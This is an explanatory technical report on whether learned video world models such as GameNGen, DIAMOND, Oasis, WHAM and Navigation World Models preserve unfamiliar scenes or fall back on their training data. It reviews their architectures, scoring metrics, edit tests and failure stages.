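# Do learned world models generalise to unfamiliar environments, or fall back on their training data?

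## What is a learned world model, and when is an environment unfamiliar to it?

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what a camera, a robot or a game player will see next, given what came before and the current action. Researchers train it on recordings, typically video with a log of the controls, and then let a person or a program steer it, for example by pressing a key to get each new frame. The network works as an interactive simulator, though nobody wrote its rules or drew its maps. Some researchers hope that such models will grow into general simulators of reality. How general they can become depends on whether the network preserves a place unlike those in its recordings or changes it into one that resembles them.

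Formally, a world model is a probability distribution over the next observation. Write $o_t$ for the observation at step $t$ (here, a video frame) and $a_t$ for the action. The model gives a probability to every possible next frame,

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_1, \dots, o_t,\; a_1, \dots, a_t),$$

and the simulator draws one frame from that distribution. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, give essentially this definition in their survey, with room for an extra condition such as a text prompt. The actions arrive one at a time while the video is under way. An ordinary video generator takes a single instruction at the start and returns the whole clip.

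The formula has no term for the state of the world. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes state from observation in the shooter *Doom*, which its neural model GameNGen simulates. The state is the contents of the game program's memory, including the map, and the observation is the pixels on the screen. GameNGen receives only pixels and key presses. According to the review *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026), many other video world models also predict observations without exposing a complete physical state. There is therefore usually no map to inspect, and information about a place's layout, meaning where its walls, paths and objects are, can be held only in the frames and in whatever the network computes from them.

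The term is older than the formula and used more loosely. Liu and colleagues trace the idea to Kenneth Craik, a mid-twentieth-century Cambridge psychologist who proposed that the mind holds a model mirroring the structure of the external world. *From Masks to Worlds* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2025) starts its account of world models in machine learning with David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2018 proposed a learned simulator for an agent to plan in. People now also apply the label to 3D scene generators and to video generators that don't take actions as input. Roboticists tend to be stricter. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) requires a model to capture how an agent and its surroundings change under actions, so generating plausible future video is not enough.

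### One step of generation

Video frames contain a lot of data, so these models usually predict a compressed code instead of pixels. A tokenizer compresses each frame into a short code and turns codes back into images. A dynamics model predicts the next code from earlier codes and the action. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model on 200 simulated control tasks. Its tokenizer compresses a colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels from about 150,000 numbers to 4,096.

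Genie, a Google DeepMind model trained on 30,000 hours of internet video of 2D platform games, runs this loop (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). The player supplies a starting image, which the tokenizer encodes, and then picks one of eight actions. The dynamics model uses the code and the action to predict the code of the second frame, and the tokenizer decodes that into a picture. The predicted code then joins the history, the player picks another action, and the model generates the third frame in the same way.

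A rollout is a sequence that a model generates in this way, with each output becoming input. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves the word "trajectory" for a sequence from the real environment. Many tests of world models compare a rollout with a trajectory.

The decoded picture is only for the player. GameNGen, too, feeds codes rather than pixels back into the model. A flaw in the decoder therefore degrades the picture without affecting the rollout. But a flaw in how the tokenizer encodes the starting image enters the history, and every later prediction builds on it.

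A model's context is the history it can use, and it is often short. GameNGen's context holds 64 frames and actions, a little over three seconds of play. Genie's holds 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds at ten frames per second. Once a frame drops out of the context, the model can no longer use it, although Valevski and colleagues noticed that much of the game's state in GameNGen persisted far longer than three seconds.

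Feeding a model's outputs back in as inputs can degrade its predictions even in familiar environments. During training, GameNGen always predicted from real past frames, but in a rollout it predicts from its own frames, whose small errors accumulate. With the player standing still, the picture degraded quickly after 20 to 30 steps. Valevski and colleagues fixed this by adding noise to the past frames during training, so that the network learned to correct errors in them. A rollout that degrades after an unfamiliar starting image is therefore weak evidence that unfamiliarity is the cause, unless the same model stays stable for the same number of steps from a familiar image.

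Most recent dynamics models produce the next code by diffusion, that is, by removing noise step by step. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, set out a common version. Take a clean code $x_1$ from the training data and a sample of pure noise $x_0$, and mix them:

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1.$$

The network receives the mixture and learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from noise to clean data. In a world model, it also receives the context and the action. To generate a frame, the simulator starts from fresh noise, uses the network to predict the direction, moves a fraction $1/K$ of the way, and repeats this $K$ times. GameNGen and Hafner and colleagues' model, Dreamer 4, both use only four steps per frame. Dreamer 4 outputs the clean code instead of the direction, because small errors in predicted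 directions accumulate over long videos. Different noise leads to a different frame, so the simulator samples from a distribution instead of giving one fixed answer. Where the context determines the next frame, the samples should be nearly identical. Genie also generates each frame in repeated steps, but without diffusion. It fills in the masked parts of the frame's code over 25 rounds.

### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

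The training distribution is the range of scenes, actions and events in a model's training data, and how often each occurs. An environment is unfamiliar, or out of distribution, if it lies outside that range. A scene inside the range can still be nearly new to the model if it is rare in the training data. In Hansen and Wang's data, for example, the 20 largest tasks supply 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest supply 0.7%.

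An environment can fall outside the range of the training data in several ways. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which covers agents that learn by trial and error, sorts test environments by what varies in them, and three of its categories also apply to world models. In its driving example, a car may meet a new city, which changes where things are, new weather and light, which change how things look, or a new road surface, which changes how things move. The survey assumes that the available actions stay fixed. World models need a fourth category because a user can also issue commands or move the camera in ways the training recordings never contained.

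The clearest case of an unfamiliar environment is a known game with a new map but the same graphics and rules, such as a maze game with its walls rearranged.

New appearance is harder to isolate. In *SolarWM*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) start their model from generated images, including stylised illustrations and surreal architecture that are uncommon in their training videos. They run several camera paths from each image, which separates problems with the scene's appearance from problems with the controls. But surreal architecture is new in layout as well as style, so the test does not fully isolate appearance.

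When an environment has new rules of motion, the starting image may still look ordinary. A photograph of a road, for example, doesn't show how well the tyres will grip. The model can only learn the new rules from earlier actions and their results in its context. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tests this in a grid world whose squares follow various mechanisms. The model was trained on each mechanism alone and then tested on pairs of them. It predicted 31.6% of outcomes correctly with no examples of the new pair in its context, and 69.3% with 256 examples and no change to its weights.

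*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) gives an example with new actions, in which a model generates video of a robot arm following command sequences that were not in its final training data. But the model had an earlier round of training on other simulated robot data, and the paper credits that round for the result. SolarWM has the same complication, because it builds on video generators that had already learned from other footage. Whether a scene is unfamiliar therefore depends on which training data it is compared with, and for a model trained in several rounds, it may be unfamiliar only relative to the data from the last round.

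Unfamiliar environments also differ in how far they are from the training data. The survey of generalisation distinguishes values inside the training range, values beyond it, and new combinations of familiar values. If the recordings show corridors by day and streets by night, a corridor by night is a new combination, which is a milder test than a corridor under water, where the conditions are beyond the training range.

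### A corridor with a closed door

Suppose the starting image is a photograph of a corridor with a window on the left and a closed door on the right. The user walks forward and opens the door. What should the frames show?

The photograph determines nearly everything about the corridor itself, so the door should stay on the right and grow as the camera approaches. But it gives almost no information about the room behind the door, which could be an office, a cupboard or a stairwell. A good model gives each of these some probability and may generate any of them. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) describes a frame as only a partial, indirect view of the world. Oh gives the example of a photograph of a diver in mid-air, from which the viewer infers a pool below the edge of the picture. The model has to invent the room, so doing that is not an error, but moving the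 door is, because the photograph shows where the door is.

The example yields four possible outcomes, and one rollout can pass through several of them.

The model may keep the door, window and walls in positions consistent with the room's geometry. It may also invent plausible content for what the photograph doesn't show. Huang and colleagues stress that when the camera reveals a region outside the starting image, the model must infer everything in it. This can go wrong even when the visible layout is preserved. In the tests in *Olaf-World* (2026), rival models often broke the style of an unfamiliar picture as they filled in newly revealed regions.

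Or the image may degrade into blur and smears until it shows no particular place. That is a failure, but an obvious one.

The last outcome is fallback, in which content resembling the training data replaces the unfamiliar scene. The frames can stay sharp throughout, even though they show a different place. Hansen and Wang describe a case in which the model replaced a maze's walls with those of a training maze but kept the player and the goal in their correct positions. Fallback can also be gradual. Bar, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *Navigation World Models* that their model, when started in an unknown place, tends to lose the scene slowly and produce views that look more and more like its training data.

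An output counts as fallback when it contradicts the input. Resemblance to the training data is not enough, because invented content also comes largely from that data. If the room behind the door closely resembles an office in the training videos, that is still invention. The resemblance can be very close, since diffusion models sometimes memorise training images. Some cases are harder to classify. If a hospital corridor opens onto a torch-lit dungeon, nothing in the photograph strictly rules it out, but few people would call it plausible.

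More details of the environment also become settled as the rollout goes on. Once the door has opened on an office, the office is part of the history. If the user steps out, comes back and finds a cupboard, the new frames contradict the earlier ones. With only three seconds of context, however, the model may no longer have the frames showing the office. A cupboard is then a valid sample given the remaining frames, although it is still a mistake from the user's point of view.

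### Scoring a rollout

Researchers usually measure pixel accuracy with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, in decibels. Take the difference between the predicted and the true value of every pixel, square it, and average over the frame to get the mean squared error, MSE. For pixel values from 0 to 255,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sqrt{\text{MSE}} = \frac{255}{10^{\,\text{PSNR}/20}}.$$

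A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means a smaller error. At 40 dB the typical pixel error is about 2.5 levels out of 255, and at 20 dB it is about 25. GameNGen scored 29.4 dB when predicting a single frame, an error of 8 or 9 levels. In a test that only encoded and decoded frames, without prediction, Hansen and Wang's tokenizer scored 38.3 dB on tasks from its training set, an error of about 3 levels, and 17.3 dB on ten unseen tasks, an error of nearly 35.

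PSNR is poor at detecting changes in layout. Suppose a generated frame is perfect except that a thin wall has moved, which puts 2% of the pixels off by 100 levels. It scores 25 dB. A frame with every wall in place but uniformly 20 levels too bright scores worse, at 22 dB.

LPIPS, the other common measure, passes both images through a trained image-recognition network and compares the internal features they produce. This matches human judgements of similarity better than comparing raw pixels does, and a lower score means the images are more similar. Hansen and Wang's tokenizer scored 0.011 on the seen tasks and 0.389 on the unseen ones.

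Both measures need a true frame for comparison, which a tester can get from a game or simulator by replaying the same actions in the real program. But the comparison soon becomes unreliable. In GameNGen, the player's speed in the rollout differs slightly from the real speed, so the two views drift apart within a few steps and the scores worsen, even though the content still resembles the game. Valevski and colleagues therefore also compared whole sets of generated and real clips statistically, but this cannot show whether a particular wall has moved.

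Predictions are even harder to score when the model has to invent something it hasn't seen. If a door really led to an office and the model generates a cupboard, PSNR and LPIPS penalise the prediction for differing from the real image, even if a cupboard was just as plausible. The average of all the possible rooms would have the lowest expected squared error, although it is a blur that matches none of them.

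When a rollout starts from a generated image of a corridor with a door, there is no real footage of what lies beyond the door to compare the rollout with. The tester can still check the rollout against the starting image by turning the camera away and back to see whether the door is in the same place.

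## What happened when early models were shown places they had not been trained on?

In the second half of 2024, three groups presented neural networks that ran 3D games in real time: *Doom*, *Counter-Strike* and a game very like *Minecraft*. They mainly wanted to show that a network could do this. They gave little evidence about unfamiliar places, often only a few illustrations or a line in a list of limitations, and much of the other evidence comes from people who used the demos. Researchers at Microsoft and Meta soon published models with counts and scores, though these measure something narrower than they first appear to.

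### Edited frames in *Doom*

GameNGen learned from recordings of a program, rather than people, playing *Doom*. Valevski and colleagues trained this agent by trial and error and recorded it throughout, from random key presses to more skilled play. The agent earned points for reaching new areas as well as for killing enemies, which encouraged it to explore more of the maps. They trained GameNGen on 70 million examples sampled at random from these recordings. Its single-frame score comes from held-out recordings, so it measures prediction on new play and provides little evidence about new maps.

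The agent did not reach every part of the game, and GameNGen makes errors in the parts the agent missed. One experiment gives an idea of how much this matters, although Valevski and colleagues ran it to check whether using a trained agent was worthwhile. They trained a second model on recordings of purely random play, which explores less of the game. They then tested both models on human play, sorting 456 examples by distance from the starting position and scoring the frame each model generated after three seconds.

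Near the start, the two models scored almost the same, at 20.9 dB with the agent's data and 20.2 dB with the random data. At medium distance they scored 20.2 and 16.5 dB, which correspond to typical pixel errors of about 25 and 38 levels. Far from the start, both did worse, at 17.5 and 15.4 dB. Both models were tested on the same examples, so the gap at medium distance came from the training recordings rather than from difficult scenery. This happened within a single game with one set of graphics and rules.

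Valevski and colleagues tested GameNGen on places that don't exist in *Doom* by changing frames from the game in a picture editor and starting the model from the result. They filled the whole 64-frame history with copies of the edited picture, each paired with "no key pressed". To encourage generalisation, they trained a new model for this test, using an agent that started from random locations.

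GameNGen ignored small local edits to a scene, but after larger ones it usually generated levels and situations absent from its training data. A monster pasted from an advanced level into an early one often stayed in the scene, moved, shot at the player and did damage. When the edit added walls, doors or pools from other areas, the model drew them from new viewpoints as the player walked around.

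Valevski and colleagues attribute the loss of small edits to the training noise that keeps GameNGen's rollouts stable. The noise trains the model to correct errors before they accumulate, but the model then also corrects small details that a user has repainted. The training therefore makes it less faithful to unusual pictures.

The larger edits are the most encouraging result from these three game simulators, and they show that GameNGen was not simply replaying stored levels. But every pasted piece came from *Doom*, so the model only had to draw new combinations of familiar parts. The paper also gives no success rate for the edits. It prints examples, describes the outcomes with words like "often" and "usually", and calls the results preliminary.

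The training data can also affect what GameNGen generates in a familiar level. If the player keeps shooting at nothing, an enemy may appear, because the agent whose play the model was trained on usually fired when enemies were present.

### A single *Counter-Strike* map

Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) used much less data in *Diffusion for World Modeling*. They trained their model, DIAMOND, on 87 hours of human play, about 5 million frames, all from Dust II, a single map in *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. To save computation, the dynamics model worked on images of 56 by 30 pixels, which a second network enlarged. People could play the result at ten frames per second on one consumer graphics card.

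DIAMOND stayed stable for hundreds of steps, but it was more likely to go wrong in parts of the map that players seldom visited. The Decoder's *AI model simulates Counter-Strike with 10 FPS on a single RTX 3090* reported that the simulation collapsed completely once a player left the usual paths. Neither account gives numbers for these failures, and Alonso and colleagues left quantitative tests of the *Counter-Strike* model to future work.

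When a player walked right up to a wall, or otherwise lost sight of the surroundings, the model could generate a different area of the map or a different weapon. Alonso and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited memory. Once the context holds little except a close-up of a wall, it could match many parts of Dust II, and the model generates one of them. This isn't strictly fallback on training data, because the remaining frames no longer show where the player is.

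An earlier, smaller version of the model fell back on its training data much more clearly. Alonso and colleagues trained it on only 2.6 hours of skilled play on Dust II, then started it from real frames and held one control fixed. Ordinary mouse movements and firing had the right effect at first. But when the fixed control made the player look straight down at the ground, at a moment when a human player would be unlikely to, the model switched to another area of the map where looking down made sense.

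The starting place was familiar, but the recordings lacked that action in that situation, and the model changed the place into one where the action was normal. This is a single printed example from a model with very little data, so it shows that such a switch can happen, but not how often.

Rare actions could also go wrong in familiar places. Players could jump again in mid-air, as many times as they liked. The Decoder attributes this to the model's lack of gravity or collision detection. Alonso and colleagues say more specifically that repeated jumps were too rare in the recordings for the model to learn that the second key press does nothing, so it wrongly generalised from ordinary jumps and applied their usual effect again.

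Alonso expected the model to keep improving with more data and computing power, since it had been trained on only 87 hours of play. That is reasonable to expect for the rarely visited corners of Dust II, because more recordings would include more visits to them. It is much less clear how more hours on Dust II would affect the model's performance on a second map, and none of the behaviour described here comes from a second map.

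### Uploaded pictures in Oasis

Anyone could try the third simulator, *Oasis* (2024), in a web browser. Decart, an AI company, and Etched, a chip designer, announced it on 31 October 2024. They described it as a world with no physics engine, in which players could move around, pick up items and break blocks, much as in *Minecraft*. Decart writes in its technical description that the model learned from gameplay footage, but doesn't say how much.

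A few days later, Decart released Custom Worlds, a feature that let users upload their own pictures as starting images. It was meant as a step towards turning any image into a playable place. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated game Oasis now turns images into playable 3D worlds* (2024), the worlds tended to stop resembling the picture very quickly. *No Game Engine Required*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, cites a *Wired* example in which a photograph of a cat turned into a blocky level in the style of *Minecraft*. Decart wrote only that a starting image from outside the model's distribution "can lead to unclear results".

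These accounts describe different failures: "unclear results" sounds like the picture degrading, while the cat is a case of the model falling back on its training data. Both could occur in one session. Decart also mentions that Oasis sometimes produced hazy output before recovering, so an uploaded photograph could go hazy and then sharpen into *Minecraft*. All of this evidence is anecdotal, and nobody quoted here counted how many uploads kept their layout, how many blurred and how many turned into blocks.

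Like DIAMOND, Oasis had trouble with empty views. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, noted that when players looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, Oasis lost their location and created a new world. Again, the frames left in the context fit almost any location, so the new world is better evidence about the model's memory than about how it handles unfamiliar places. Google DeepMind's Genie 2, the subject of Willison's post, could redraw some places after they had left the view.

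Elefant, a start-up that builds game-playing agents, offers another anecdote. In *AI agent breaks AI generated Minecraft*, it describes connecting its *Minecraft* agent to Oasis, so that Oasis generated the pictures and the agent chose the actions. The combination tended to collapse into noise after a few seconds. Elefant guessed that each network was receiving data unlike its training data. That is plausible, but accumulated errors could have had the same effect.

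Decart expected larger models and datasets to fix most of Oasis's shortcomings. Its later product, an add-on described in *How to Play Oasis 2.0*, instead avoids the problem by restyling a running game of *Minecraft*. The real game supplies the layout, and the network changes how the game looks.

Other developers kept working on the original idea. *A Deep Neural Network that turns Any Image into a Playable Game* (abhisheksensharma, 2026) presents clips from a 516-million-parameter model that runs on one consumer graphics card. The model starts from pictures found with Google Image Search, none of which were in the training set. But the pictures may still closely resemble the training data, and a compilation of clips doesn't show how many attempts failed.

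### Counting which edits survive

Microsoft researchers used a count instead of relying on this kind of impression. *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation* (Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues, 2025) describes WHAM, a model they built for *Bleeding Edge*, an online combat game between two teams of four. They trained the largest version, with 1.6 billion parameters, on about 500,000 recordings of individual players across all seven of the game's maps, equivalent to more than seven years of continuous play. WHAM's context is ten frames, or one second.

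The researchers interviewed 27 people who work in game development and learned that designers want to change a generated scene by hand and have the change stay. To test such edits, they took calm scenes from held-out recordings and added one of three elements to each: a power cell (an object in the game), another player's character, or a vertical jump pad (part of the map). They put each element in a location that was plausible but new for that element.

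WHAM then received the last one, five or ten frames of the edited sequence, with no buttons pressed, and generated one second of video. The researchers repeated this ten times for each edited sequence and number of frames, producing 600 videos. Seven of the researchers judged whether the inserted element stayed recognisable for the whole second, without knowing how many frames WHAM had received. A video also passed if an inserted character left the view in a plausible way. Two people independently judged each of 300 videos. They agreed on 270, and the stricter verdict counted for the other 30.

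The paper gives its results as percentages, and the counts below follow from the number of videos in each condition.

| Inserted element | Survived, one edited frame | Survived, five edited frames |
|---|---|---|
| Power cell | 46 of 80 (58%) | 69 of 80 (86%) |
| Character | 36 of 80 (45%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Vertical jump pad | 23 of 40 (58%) | 39 of 40 (98%) |

In total, 105 of 200 edits survived with one frame and 176 of 200 with five. Ten frames brought no further substantial improvement.

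In the one-frame test, WHAM's only input frame clearly showed the object, so no unedited frames contradicted the edit. The object still failed to last a second in nearly half of the videos. Users of something like Custom Worlds also supply only one picture, which on this evidence is the weakest way to show a model a place. Repeating the picture isn't always enough either, since GameNGen ignored small edits even with 64 copies of the edited frame in its history.

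Judges marked only seven of the 600 videos as unusable because of distortion or implausible events. Failed edits therefore usually produced clean, believable gameplay without the inserted element. This is a small-scale example of falling back on the training data, and someone who hadn't seen the starting frame would not notice it.

Some scenes were much harder for WHAM than others. In one, a small power cell tended to vanish or turn into another object or character. In another, a character who stood out poorly from the background disappeared easily. WHAM also handled a jump pad badly where it was much smaller than in the real game and stood in an unusual spot. Kanervisto and colleagues suspect that size, contrast and location were responsible. Only location relates to unfamiliarity, while the problems with size and contrast suggest that WHAM sometimes gave the object too little weight from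 the start.

The test was also easy. All three elements belong to *Bleeding Edge*, the camera stood still, and the test covered only a second. The hardest case was a jump pad in a part of the map where none ever appears in the game or the recordings, and WHAM kept it. But no edit moved a wall or blocked a path, so the count measures how well WHAM keeps familiar objects in new places, not how it would handle a new map.

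### A robot in unfamiliar buildings

Bar and colleagues scored their model, Navigation World Models, on a whole dataset of places it had never seen. The model has 1 billion parameters and uses four frames of context to predict future views from a moving robot's camera. Each action consists of a movement, a turn and a time gap of up to 16 seconds, so the model can predict several seconds ahead in one step.

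The training data came from four collections of robot recordings. RECON has 40 hours of outdoor driving by a small wheeled robot in nine environments. HuRoN has more than 75 hours from a Roomba moving among people indoors. SCAND has 8.7 hours from a wheeled and a legged robot on a university campus in Texas, and TartanDrive has 5 hours from an off-road vehicle. Bar and colleagues left a fifth collection, Go Stanford, out of training to serve as the unknown environment. It has about 25 hours of video from two remote-controlled robots in at least 27 Stanford buildings.

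The test compared the model's prediction of the view four seconds ahead with the real frame, using 500 random examples from each dataset. The model's LPIPS, where lower is better, was 0.295 in the familiar environments of RECON and 0.658 in the unfamiliar buildings of Go Stanford. PSNR fell from 15.3 to 11.0 dB, so the typical pixel error rose from about 44 to 72 on a scale of 0 to 255. A version of the model that received the time gap but no movement commands scored an LPIPS of 0.760 on RECON. The full model's score on Go Stanford was closer to that than to its own score on RECON.

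Accumulated error probably doesn't explain the gap between the RECON and Go Stanford scores. The RECON score is identical to one from the paper's single-step tests, where the model predicts four seconds ahead in a single prediction. If the Go Stanford score comes from the same procedure, as seems likely, the gap arose without the model building on its own earlier outputs.

It is unclear how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity and how much from Go Stanford itself. Its video is low-resolution, which is why Bar and colleagues used it only for testing, and was shot with a fisheye camera, which bends straight lines. So the layout, the look of the scenes and the optics all changed at once. Known datasets also differ in difficulty, as the middle column shows.

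| Test data | LPIPS, robot data only | LPIPS, with Ego4D added |
|---|---|---|
| Go Stanford (unknown) | 0.658 | 0.652 |
| RECON (known) | 0.295 | 0.368 |
| HuRoN (known) | 0.250 | 0.377 |
| SCAND (known) | 0.403 | 0.398 |
| TartanDrive (known) | 0.414 | 0.430 |

The model still does far worse on Go Stanford than on TartanDrive, the worst of the known sets, so the gap is real, though the usual comparison with RECON exaggerates it. A fairer test would compare two models on Go Stanford, one of them trained on it from the start. The closest experiment in the paper trained the model for 2,000 more steps on recordings from the unknown environment, which lowered LPIPS only from 0.652 to 0.650. That may have been too few steps, or much of the error may come from the footage and would remain even after more training on the same buildings. The experiment can't separate these explanations. A test that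 changed only the layout would help, and this is possible in the mazes on which researchers later retrained the model.

The last column of the table shows the results after Bar and colleagues added 908 hours of video from Ego4D to the training data. People filmed these videos with wearable cameras while they walked, cycled or shopped. The videos don't include movement commands, so the model learned from them using only the time gap. Bar and colleagues call the gain in the unknown environment significant, but in LPIPS it is 0.006, with a spread of 0.002 to 0.003 between repeated samples. DreamSim, another measure of perceived difference, improved a little more clearly, from 0.478 to 0.464.

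At this model size, adding Ego4D to the training data worsened predictions in familiar environments much more than it improved them in the unfamiliar one. LPIPS, for which higher is worse, rose by 0.073 on RECON and by 0.127 on HuRoN. Bar and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the robot data fits those environments more closely. SCAND was the exception, with a slight improvement. They point out that it contains moving people, and that Ego4D provides many more examples of them.

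None of these scores can show fallback, since a blur, an invented corridor and a scene from RECON could all score equally badly. The evidence for fallback comes from Bar and colleagues' observations of rollouts from unfamiliar images. As they expected, the model invented paths and broke down sooner than in known environments. They also describe the slow drift towards training data as a common failure and give an example. They call it mode collapse, a term from image generation for when a model's outputs shrink to a few familiar kinds.

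Bar and colleagues describe this only as "common". They didn't count how many rollouts ended that way, measure how long the change took or identify which of the training datasets the frames came to resemble. Their observation deserves some weight because they knew their training data well, and it fits what users saw in Oasis. But it can't support a claim about how often world models fall back on their training data.

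Like Decart and Alonso, Bar and colleagues thought that scale would probably solve the problem, in their case through longer context and more training data. Their own small increases in scale barely changed the score on Go Stanford. A smaller version of the model scored 0.656, and a version with two frames of context instead of four scored 0.655, against 0.652 for the full model. Going from two frames to four is a very modest increase, so these results don't refute the prediction, but they give no sign that the gap was about to close.

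## At which stage of the model is the new scene lost?

Bar and colleagues scored finished pictures, so their results don't show whether the model misread the starting image or read it correctly and then predicted badly. These faults need different repairs. Hansen and Wang scored the parts separately in their 2026 study of hallucination in world models. They define hallucination as rollouts that look fluent but drift from what the real environment would do.

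Hansen and Wang's model follows the design of Dreamer 4 and has about 350 million parameters. *MMBench2 World Model Checkpoints* (Hansen and Wang, 2026), the page for the released models, lists 100 million for the tokenizer and 250 million for the dynamics model. The dataset holds 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking figures, mazes and arcade games. Hansen and Wang trained the model on 200 of these tasks and held out the other ten.

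They also varied the behaviour in the recordings on purpose. In some, skilled programs play the tasks, sometimes with noisy, reversed or missing commands. Others show random actions, no actions, or people at a keyboard.

Hansen and Wang made the ten unseen tasks for this study, but the tasks come from four simulator families that were also used for training tasks, and half are small arcade games. The tasks don't test new layouts, new appearances and new rules of motion separately, and most of the results are averaged over all ten.

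### A maze with the wrong walls

The new scene can be lost as early as the tokenizer, before the model has predicted anything. Hansen and Wang call this perceptual hallucination. Their example is the maze that came out with the right player and goal but the wrong walls. One plausible explanation is that the player moves constantly in the training videos, while the walls take only a few arrangements. A tokenizer can then do well in training by encoding the player's exact position but only which of the known wall arrangements is present.

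The maze is only an illustration, since the paper's tables don't report how often the tokenizer substituted walls from its training data or how often it produced a blur. They do give the average pixel error when the tokenizer encodes and decodes real frames, and this report adds typical errors in levels out of 255.

| Tokenizer | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Wang's, as first trained | 38.3 dB (3 levels) | 17.3 dB (35 levels) |
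| The same, fine-tuned on the new tasks | 39.7 dB (3 levels) | 38.0 dB (3 levels) |
| Wan 2.1 | 36.5 dB (4 levels) | 36.6 dB (4 levels) |

Wan 2.1, the tokenizer of a general video generator, was slightly worse than Hansen and Wang's tokenizer on the 200-task model's training tasks but much better on the new tasks, without any fine-tuning. Three other ready-made tokenizers also scored about the same on both sets, at 31 to 33 dB. All four were trained on datasets several orders of magnitude larger than Hansen and Wang's.

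Wan's broader training is the likeliest explanation for the difference, though the designs differ too. The size of the code doesn't explain it, because Hansen and Wang's tokenizer and Wan both use 4,096 numbers per frame. Wan also has only slightly more parameters, at 127 million against 102 million. Either way, learned models don't inherently lose unfamiliar scenes at this stage, and a developer can avoid much of the loss by using a broadly trained tokenizer.

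In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) report a related result from Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They changed colours and measured how often a planner using the world model still succeeded. For a model that had learned its encoder on this task, recolouring the agent cut the success rate from 50.8% to 12%. A model with a broadly trained, frozen encoder started much lower, at 20%, and fell only to 18%, but recolouring the background halved its success rate.

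A world model can encode the starting image accurately and still predict the following frames badly. Hansen and Wang compared the ready-made tokenizers only on copying frames, not as parts of a world model. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, trained dynamics models on robot-arm video using the tokenizer of FLUX.1, a general image generator. With that tokenizer unchanged, the squared pixel error of the predictions was 2.4 times as high on unfamiliar robot setups as on familiar ones. The tokenizer's own copying error was tiny by comparison, so nearly all of the error arose in the dynamics model.

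### Commands that have no effect

A dynamics model can produce a believable next frame while ignoring the command. Hansen and Wang call this action marginalisation, and they test for it by shuffling. The model predicts one step ahead from real past frames, once with the correct actions and once with actions taken from other examples in the batch. The score is a ratio of the two errors:

$$R = \frac{\text{prediction error with shuffled actions}}{\text{prediction error with the correct actions}}.$$

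If the model ignores the actions, shuffling them changes nothing and $R$ is 1. Hansen and Wang count actions as ignored when $R$ is below 1.1. Their model scored 1.59 on ten tasks from its training set and 1.12 on the ten unseen tasks. On recordings of skilled play alone, its score for the unseen tasks was 1.08, which is below the threshold.

*Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) points out that a high ratio shows the model uses the action input. It doesn't show that the prediction would stay the same if someone wrote the same command in another format, or that the predicted effect is right. A model that turned left whenever the player pressed right, but got the other commands right, would still do worse with shuffled actions.

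Scardecchia and Yang found a similar drop on real robot video. Shuffling the actions raised the error by about 100% on familiar setups but only 21 to 26% on unfamiliar ones. Part of that drop occurs because the errors on unfamiliar setups were larger to start with, so the same absolute increase is a smaller percentage. Hansen and Wang's ratio has the same weakness.

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, give a formula for how a model comes to ignore commands. Let $T(s' \mid s, a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$, and let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the player in the recordings chooses $a$ there. Averaging over the player's choices gives

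$$T^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \int T(s' \mid s, a)\, \pi(a \mid s)\, da.$$

The action no longer appears on the left-hand side. If the player nearly always does the same thing in a given situation, this average predicts the recordings almost as well as the full rule does, so training gives the model little reason to use the action. In Push-T, for example, a skilled player who is far from the block moves towards it. A model can therefore learn that the agent approaches the block, and keep predicting this when the user steers away. DIAMOND's jump to another part of Dust II when the player looked at the ground may have a similar cause.

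Nam and colleagues held the situation fixed and changed the action. The models' predictions changed least in situations where the recorded players' goals had most constrained their behaviour.

They also tested some models without a tokenizer, giving them the true positions of the objects instead of pictures. The new tasks combined familiar positions and actions in unfamiliar ways. Planning worked as well as before or better when the agent only had to move through free space. When it had to push or grasp something, planning got worse and prediction errors often rose by a factor of ten to a thousand. A dynamics model can therefore fail on new combinations even when it receives perfect information about the scene.

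### Rollouts that leave the possible

Hansen and Wang's third failure is scene divergence, in which the rollout departs from anything that could have happened. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a maze. The rollout matches the real frames early on, but by step 17 it shows the agent in a part of the maze that the agent never visits in the real run.

Alrasheed and colleagues distinguish a state that no action could produce, such as a dissolved wall, from a possible state that doesn't follow from the action taken. Ignored commands lead to the second kind of state.

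Hansen and Wang measure divergence more crudely, by comparing the rollout with a video that simply repeats the last real frame:

$$\Delta\text{PSNR} = \text{PSNR}(\text{rollout}) - \text{PSNR}(\text{last frame repeated}).$$

They call a scene divergent when this value is zero or less. The label does not reliably identify impossible events, because a rollout that shows possible events with slightly wrong timing can also score worse than a still picture, especially in a task where little moves.

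The model scored 3.0 dB higher than the repeated frame on the ten seen tasks and 12.4 dB lower on the unseen tasks. The lower score is weak evidence about the dynamics model, because the repeated frame is a real picture that never passed through the tokenizer. The model's frames all come from a decoder that redraws the unseen tasks with a typical error of 35 levels, so even perfect predictions of the codes would have produced bad pictures.

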